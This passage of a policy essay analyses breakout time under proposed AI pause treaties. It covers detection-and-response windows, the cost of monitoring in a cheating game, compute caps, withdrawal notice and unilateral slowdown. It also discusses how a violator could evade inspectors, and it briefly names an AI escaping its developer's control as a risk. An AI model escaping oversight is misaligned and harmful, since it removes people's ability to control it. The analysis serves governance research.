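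The team expects a secret project to advance slowly past its starting level. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research. A developer with a tenth of that half would have 20 times as many chips as a project with 500,000. At that ratio, the slowdown formula implies that the secret project would advance about ten times more slowly, with a range of five to 15 times. This estimate extends the formula beyond the tenfold cut that the team simulated. It also leaves out what the project could learn from others, which might be a lot because Plan A would make all AI research public.

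Larsen writes that many on the team "had different intuitions" about covert projects, that they remain substantially uncertain, and that more work could greatly improve the analysis. A single interval can't show whether everyone was unsure or whether some members were confident of a low figure and others of a high one, but publishing each member's estimate would. The team has already published members' median estimates for when AI will fully automate coding, which range from 2027 to 2030.

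### How many independent estimates there are

Several publications appear to support the AI Futures Project's numbers, but many of them share its model, sources or authors. For example, two publications estimate the effect of a proposed waiting period between training a model and using it for AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the team's estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to five months. A day later, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate a delay of about four months for superintelligence. Their result helps to check that the team ran the model correctly, but a mistake in the model would affect both estimates.

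The figures for hidden chips have a similar problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the team's estimate that authorities could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is close to the top of the interval for a secret project, as expected, since both figures come from the same analysis. The blog's author also wrote parts of Plan A.

Forecasts of AI progress overlap too. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) bases a very short forecast largely on METR's study of Anthropic and on an extrapolation from it by Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote *AI 2040*. If METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is too high, every forecast that relies on it will err in the same direction.

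Statistics offers a simple way to see how much this matters. If n experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, ten experts are worth about 1.6 independent experts, and no number of further experts could raise the total above 1.7. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI forecasters, but those who read the same reports and use the same model could easily have one that high. An eleventh person from the same circle would add very little. Someone who has run a Chinese developer's training cluster, or built data centres, might add much more, even if they knew less about AI forecasting.

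Judgement also affects results after a model has run. In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's decision to postpone a pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Lifland adds that the team thinks this estimate is slightly too low. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) likewise distinguishes the model's output from the team's "all-things-considered views", which give some weight to extrapolating AI companies' revenue, although the team warns that revenue trends often change. It is reasonable to correct a model for its known faults, but an outsider who reruns it can't reproduce the final estimate, so the team should publish both numbers, as it did for the pretraining delay.

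### What a forecasting record can tell

The AI Futures Project has an unusually detailed forecasting record. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described month by month how AI might reach superintelligence by the end of 2027, and many of its predictions were specific enough to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the preliminary estimate to about 75%.

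The score depends on how one combines the predictions. When Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped them by category, different averages ranged from 58% to 66%. Treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse measure. They also scored their own predictions, although they published a result showing that they had expected faster progress than occurred.

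The same scenario overestimated average progress, but it may have underestimated how soon AI would speed up its own development, the ability that matters most for takeoff. Jurkovic reports Greenblatt's calculation that the speedup METR found at Anthropic in autumn 2026 doesn't occur in *AI 2027* until around March 2027.

This record is evidence that the team makes serious, checkable forecasts, but it doesn't show how to correct the estimate that China would need a year to catch up. If progress ran at 75% of the expected pace, the leader would move more slowly before a halt and the follower would move more slowly after it, so the error might partly cancel out. The team also hasn't had a chance to learn from mistakes about catch-up times, because no leading developer has halted.

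### Why a good review can miss a wrong answer

Experts can agree that every input to a model is reasonable and still miss a mistake in how the model combines them. For example, some models of AI progress multiply all the training compute a developer has ever used by the efficiency of its current methods. In such a model, cutting the developer's compute by a factor of ten slows progress by about half at most, because each new method is also treated as improving training runs that finished years ago. The AI Futures Project rejected this approach and counts each operation at the efficiency of the methods in use when it took place. This is why it gets a sixfold slowdown, even though both approaches could use the same estimates of compute and software progress.

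The team's version also simplifies. It treats all AI progress as one continuous training run, but developers sometimes have to start a new model from scratch. Restarting would take longer for a project with few chips, so the real slowdown could be more than sixfold. Reviewers could spot this simplification by reading the equations, but they couldn't estimate the resulting error without data from developers that had lost most of their compute.

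The breakout formula came within three months of xAI's actual time, but the analyst already knew the answer. A stricter test would have experts and forecasting models predict when a named developer will match a named AI model on benchmarks chosen beforehand. Followers release models every few months, so the first results could arrive within a year. The test would show who understands how followers keep up with an advancing leader, but that leader would still be publishing, selling access and losing staff to rivals. It would not test forecasts of what happens once followers lose those sources.

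## Using breakout time to set the terms of a pause or slowdown

Governments that agreed to a pause would have to decide how closely to inspect one another, how many chips to allow and how to respond to a violation. All three decisions depend on how quickly a violator could succeed, and governments would have to make them before anyone could test the forecasts of breakout time.

### The detection-and-response rule

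An agreement gives enough warning only if

detection time + response time < breakout time

Response time is the time needed to confirm the evidence, choose a response and carry it out. Subtracting it from breakout time gives the response window, the longest that detection can take. If the violator already has a near-frontier model, catch-up time replaces breakout time in this calculation.

A detection time that is short enough at the start of a pause may be too long later. In Gan's main example, catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months a year later. If inspectors took ten months to discover a breakout, the leader would have two months to respond at the start of the pause, but a year later the discovery would come too late. The next table shows Gan's catch-up times minus two possible response times.

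| Month of the pause when the breakout starts | Catch-up time | Latest useful detection if the response takes 2 months | Latest useful detection if it takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 10.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 6.6 months | 4.6 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 3.7 months | 1.7 months |

Gan suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or ending the pause sooner. A fixed end date helps protect the leader's position, because the leader restarts then even if it hasn't detected a violation. On Gan's figures, a follower would have to break out before about month 16 of a 24-month pause to catch up before the scheduled restart. But a fixed end date doesn't stop a violator from building something dangerous in the meantime.

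The time needed to respond depends on the type of response. In Gan's account, the leader responds by restarting its own research. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and escalate to disrupting the project if necessary. Sanctions seem unlikely to stop a project that is a few months from finishing, so a short response window leaves mostly the harsher options.

Both sides of the rule are uncertain, so a government shouldn't compare averages. For the actor with 10,000 chips in the two-actor example, it should plan for something like 14 months, not the median of nearly five years. Detection also depends on luck. Gan assumes that evidence turns up at random at a steady rate of m findings a month, so the chance of discovering a breakout within a window of w months is

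1 − e^(−m × w)

A 90% chance of detection within the window requires an average detection time of less than half the window. That is about five months for a 12-month window and about two and a half months for a 5.74-month window.

### Choosing the permitted level by the time to danger

A September 2026 proposal, modelled on the Iran deal, would use breakout time to decide which AI models to allow. Under a pause, a skilled and well-funded team should need at least two to three years to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. The proposal defines a dangerous model as one that can improve itself without human help or assist someone in a biological weapons attack.

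The author prefers this to freezing development at the current frontier. A model 80% of the way to being dangerous might be harmless, but a violator could use it to speed up research and cover the remaining 20% before inspectors noticed. The permitted level therefore has to be low enough to leave time for detection, even if that means withdrawing models that are safe to use.

The author wants one year of warning to give slow institutions time to react. The rest of the two to three years is a safety margin in case the estimate is wrong. The author admits that a year is somewhat arbitrary, but points out that many organisations hold top-level meetings only once a year.

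Governments could reach the target by limiting chips, models or both, and could tighten either limit later. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, governments might withdraw the most capable permitted model. They would reduce the number of chips anyone could hold if someone published an open-weight model above the limit. The author's "gut instinct" is that a pause should begin by destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

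The author's forecasts suggest that deleting models would not be enough. The author thinks that, at current rates, AI is one to two years from fully improving itself. Deletion can push developers back only as far as the best open-weight models, which the author puts six to eight months behind the frontier. If developers took six to eight months to regain that ground, they would be 18 to 32 months from AI that fully improves itself. That total reaches two years only under the longer forecasts and never reaches three. The gap has probably narrowed since the author's estimate. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on 3 December, which would reduce the range to about 15 to 27 months.

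Chip limits would have to supply the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in R&D compute slows progress sixfold. At that rate, stretching one year to three requires limiting a violator to about a quarter of a leading developer's R&D compute. If deletion had already stretched the year to 18 months, a limit of about 40% would be enough. At the low end of the team's range, where a tenfold cut slows progress only 3.5-fold, the violator would have to be limited to about an eighth without deletion. The target therefore looks attainable with strict chip limits, at least for self-improving AI. The author gives no forecast for biological weapons. If open-weight models were already close to being useful for them, no agreement could restore two years of warning.

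Deleting the models would also set back their developers less than it seems, because they would still have the training code, the data and the staff. Based on the outside estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute, OpenAI could retrain that model in about 100 days with 270,000 H100s. Deletion would hinder outsiders more, since they could no longer steal the weights or distil the models, but a single hidden copy would undo the deletion.

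### When monitoring costs more than a pause is worth

An agreement can satisfy the detection-and-response rule and still fail if its members decide that monitoring isn't worth the cost. Gan studies this with a game between two countries, a leader and a follower. Each country decides whether to join a pause and pay for monitoring, and then whether to comply or secretly advance. These are the payoffs before the cost of monitoring.

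| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Gan chose the numbers behind these payoffs and says he has no evidence for the most important ones. A country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and the two countries share control equally unless only one of them advances. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

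Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. With monitoring, a country caught in time gets 1.0 instead of 3.2, because its rival restarts. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−m × w) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−m × w))

which simplifies to

m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed. In Gan's model, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, where m is the number of findings a month. Neither country will give up more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so m can't exceed 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056. Monitoring can be both sufficient and acceptable to the two countries only if the window is at least 6.89 months. Once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months.

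| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings a month needed | Value of cooperating after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, enough monitoring would still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race, which is worth 1.0, than pay for it. Monitoring is weak even while the agreement holds. It needs to give only a 32% chance of discovering a breakout in time, because the countries also have a lot to lose from a race. The most monitoring both would pay for gives a 49% chance at the start of the pause, so a government that wanted 90% couldn't get it on this budget.

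The 18.9 months depend heavily on Gan's inputs.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
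| Follower's own research is worth 18% of the leader's compute | 2.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The 18% row is closest to China's estimated share of compute, so an agreement between the United States and China might last less than three months under Gan's other assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to about a year and a half. The row where the leader would win 60% of control is also plausible. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement that makes it permanently second, and that the United States should be ready to use trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. A follower that expects a smaller share gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat.

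In Gan's game, a more dangerous race can also make the agreement harder to enforce. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the catch-up model, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart doesn't deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the threat believable, and cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4. A government that believes the risks are this high needs a response other than racing, such as disrupting the violator's project.

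Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040, much longer than any of these limits. Freezing the follower's chip stock would help most, because its catch-up time would stop shrinking and this deadline would never arrive.

### Compute limits and notice periods

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limits in computing operations (FLOP) instead of months. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. People could keep using existing models.

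A group of 16 H100s would need almost 200 years to perform a run of 10^26 operations, so it could not realistically match the frontier with today's methods. But if methods improved threefold a year, a run started on the same group three years from now could match today's frontier in about seven years, and one started five years from now could do so in about ten months. Small clusters would probably benefit less than this from new methods, but the calculation still explains why the treaty also bans research into better methods. Scher and colleagues warn that if methods kept improving at the historical rate, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They also worry about sudden jumps, such as the Transformer, which they credit with about two years' worth of progress.

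They think a research ban is enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest a breach of the ban.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place makes breakout time short, but they argue that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough. Whether they are right depends on how a country breaks out. If it expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, the others would know at once and could use the entire breakout time to respond. In the two-actor example that would be 13 months, though a country with experienced developers would need less. If the country used a secret cluster instead, the others would lose most of that time.

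The treaty mainly controls training. Scher and colleagues say that once a model can substantially automate AI research, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would be more invasive. That matters more now than when they wrote in 2025, because AI already seems to account for a good part of the acceleration at Anthropic.

A treaty also needs rules for leaving. Lennart Finke, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends an initial term of five years, with earlier withdrawal allowed in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke has in mind an outsider that suddenly gets enough chips and starts to build a data centre. A member that wanted to stay ahead of the outsider would have to wait out the notice period, so the notice shouldn't be longer than the record time for building a data centre, about four months.

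Four months' notice for withdrawal is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. The New START nuclear treaty required three months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years. Finke assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent an outsider's purchases, and that construction doesn't get faster. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

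The four months cover only construction. With a four-month build and the other assumptions of the two-actor example, an outsider with 100,000 H100s would need about 13 months to match the frontier. Members could discover the site months after work began, give notice and still have time to act. But a member that wants to leave for its own advantage could also use the notice period to prepare data and test code within the limits, then start its main run the day those limits end. Other members should therefore measure the response window from the notice, not from the day those limits end.

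### Slowing down without an agreement

No such treaty exists, so the immediate question is whether the United States could slow down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are large, and safe development seems possible. But he does want American companies to slow down, and he proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. The law would also let the government block dangerous training, and it would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help develop the next one.

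Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. One commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later training anyway. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic will wait longer if necessary and will hold back each new frontier model from capabilities research for 14 days.

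The AI Futures Project supports much of this but thinks it gains far too little time. According to Lifland, the team estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues. A 14-day waiting period applied throughout the acceleration would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day period by about two months. Amodei's description of the six weeks can still be right, because it concerns Anthropic's position among its competitors, while the team is estimating when dangerous AI arrives.

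The main disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take "many years" and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. If the lead is 6 to 12 months, as Amodei says, and China gets 50–80% of its progress from diffusion, the constant-speed model gives a rough catch-up time of 8 to 24 months after a complete American halt. That might allow the year or two that Amodei wants, but not the many years that Lifland thinks are needed.

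The AI Futures Project would therefore have the United States stop AI research now, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to stop and then resume from a worse position, and prefers to adjust the speed of development as the risks change.

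A country that slows down can keep its lead for much longer than one that stops. In Gan's main example, the leader stays ahead if it uses about 0.9% of its compute for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. The same formula gives about 9% for a follower whose own research is worth 18% of the leader's compute, which better represents China. AI Futures Project points out that a slowdown would also leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and less to steal, which would hold China back somewhat.

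These results make a cap on research compute look feasible. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a 15% cap from January 2027, with companies moving the rest of their compute to customers and safety research. They estimate that this would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably not enough on its own. Parrack is more optimistic about the United States slowing down unilaterally. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, which Parrack estimates makes its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could therefore match China's research speed with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. Parrack adds that going slower might lose little time overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back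 by weeks to months.

How a country slows down may matter as much as the size of the slowdown. Gan compares several policies the United States could follow while the follower races. For this example, Gan assumes that a leader developing at full speed without a rival would have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the danger ends when one country reaches the top of the scale | Chance if it lasts until both do |
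|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly limit on risk | 97% | 99% |
| Delay before using new models for research | 87% | 97% |
| 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

Limits on risk and delays in using new models slow the leader most when its AI is already very capable. The follower can then catch up at the most dangerous stage, so a rule that makes the leader safer can increase the total risk. Amodei's waiting period is a rule of this kind, though Gan's may be stricter. Westover (2026) similarly objects in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that a regulator who blocks only dangerous models may slow development too late. The percentages are based on invented risks, but the argument for slowing down early doesn't depend on their exact values.

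The last column is less encouraging for any country acting alone. If the first country to finish can't stop the second from causing a catastrophe, even a 12-month American pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. In that case, slowing down at home would have to be a step towards an agreement that also made the second country safer.

### If the agreement collapses

According to Larsen, Tom Davidson objects that Plan A would create "dry tinder". Companies would keep adding chips during the slowdown but couldn't use most of them to advance AI. If the agreement broke down, they could quickly switch all their chips to research. In Gan's model, if the number of chips doubled every six months for two years, companies would have 16 times as many, and research would be four times as fast as with the original stock.

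Larsen suggests a version of Plan A that mainly limits compute, and notes that it would also be easier to enforce. In the comments on Larsen's article, someone defending the plan replies that better methods would spread to secret projects and help them too, but that legal developers with many chips and old methods would stay ahead because chips don't spread that way.

Whether to freeze the number of chips or let it grow under monitoring depends on how the agreement is most likely to fail. A growing stock of monitored chips helps against a small secret project while the agreement lasts, but it makes an open collapse more dangerous, because a major power that left could keep its chips. Open withdrawal has precedents, including the United States leaving the Iran nuclear deal. A freeze looks safer if members are likely to withdraw openly, but it would be expensive because companies also want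 chips to serve customers.

### Whether matching the frontier is decisive

Some critics doubt that a country would gain much by catching up. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. Parrack argues that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. In Gan's simulation, a follower overtakes the leader during a three-year pause, but the leader restarts and still finishes first.

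This is a strong objection to treating the moment of catch-up as defeat. Gan accepts that the game applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it before its rival recovered. If only finishing first mattered, the follower's breakout in the main example wouldn't be decisive, and the 6.89-month requirement would be meaningless.

This argument is much weaker if the concern is an accident or an attack. A model that can help make a biological weapon is dangerous even if another country has a better one, and so is an AI that escapes its developer's control. For those risks, the relevant breakout time ends when the violator reaches the dangerous level, regardless of who is ahead. An agreement should therefore specify the harm it is meant to prevent before anyone calculates how much warning it gives.

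### The risks of publishing a figure

A published breakout time could mislead people or encourage the race it is supposed to prevent. A government might put off inspections if the estimate is long, or decide that an agreement is hopeless if it is short. The figures are also easy to quote without their assumptions. Gan describes the 18.9 months as a boundary that holds for the stated inputs, not an estimate of how long a treaty would last, but a newspaper could easily report that a treaty would last 18.9 months.

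People already use the short American lead to support different policies. Amodei cites it to argue that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice, and Lifland cites it to argue that the United States needs an international agreement. Keeping the estimate secret wouldn't settle these arguments. Governments would still act on some estimate, and outsiders couldn't find the mistakes in it.

Publishing a breakout estimate as a range for a named actor and target, with the date and main assumptions, would make it less likely to be misused. The estimate would also need regular updates during a pause. Governments have a better case for keeping secret how quickly they expect to detect and respond to a violation, because a violator could use that information to work out how quickly it would have to finish.
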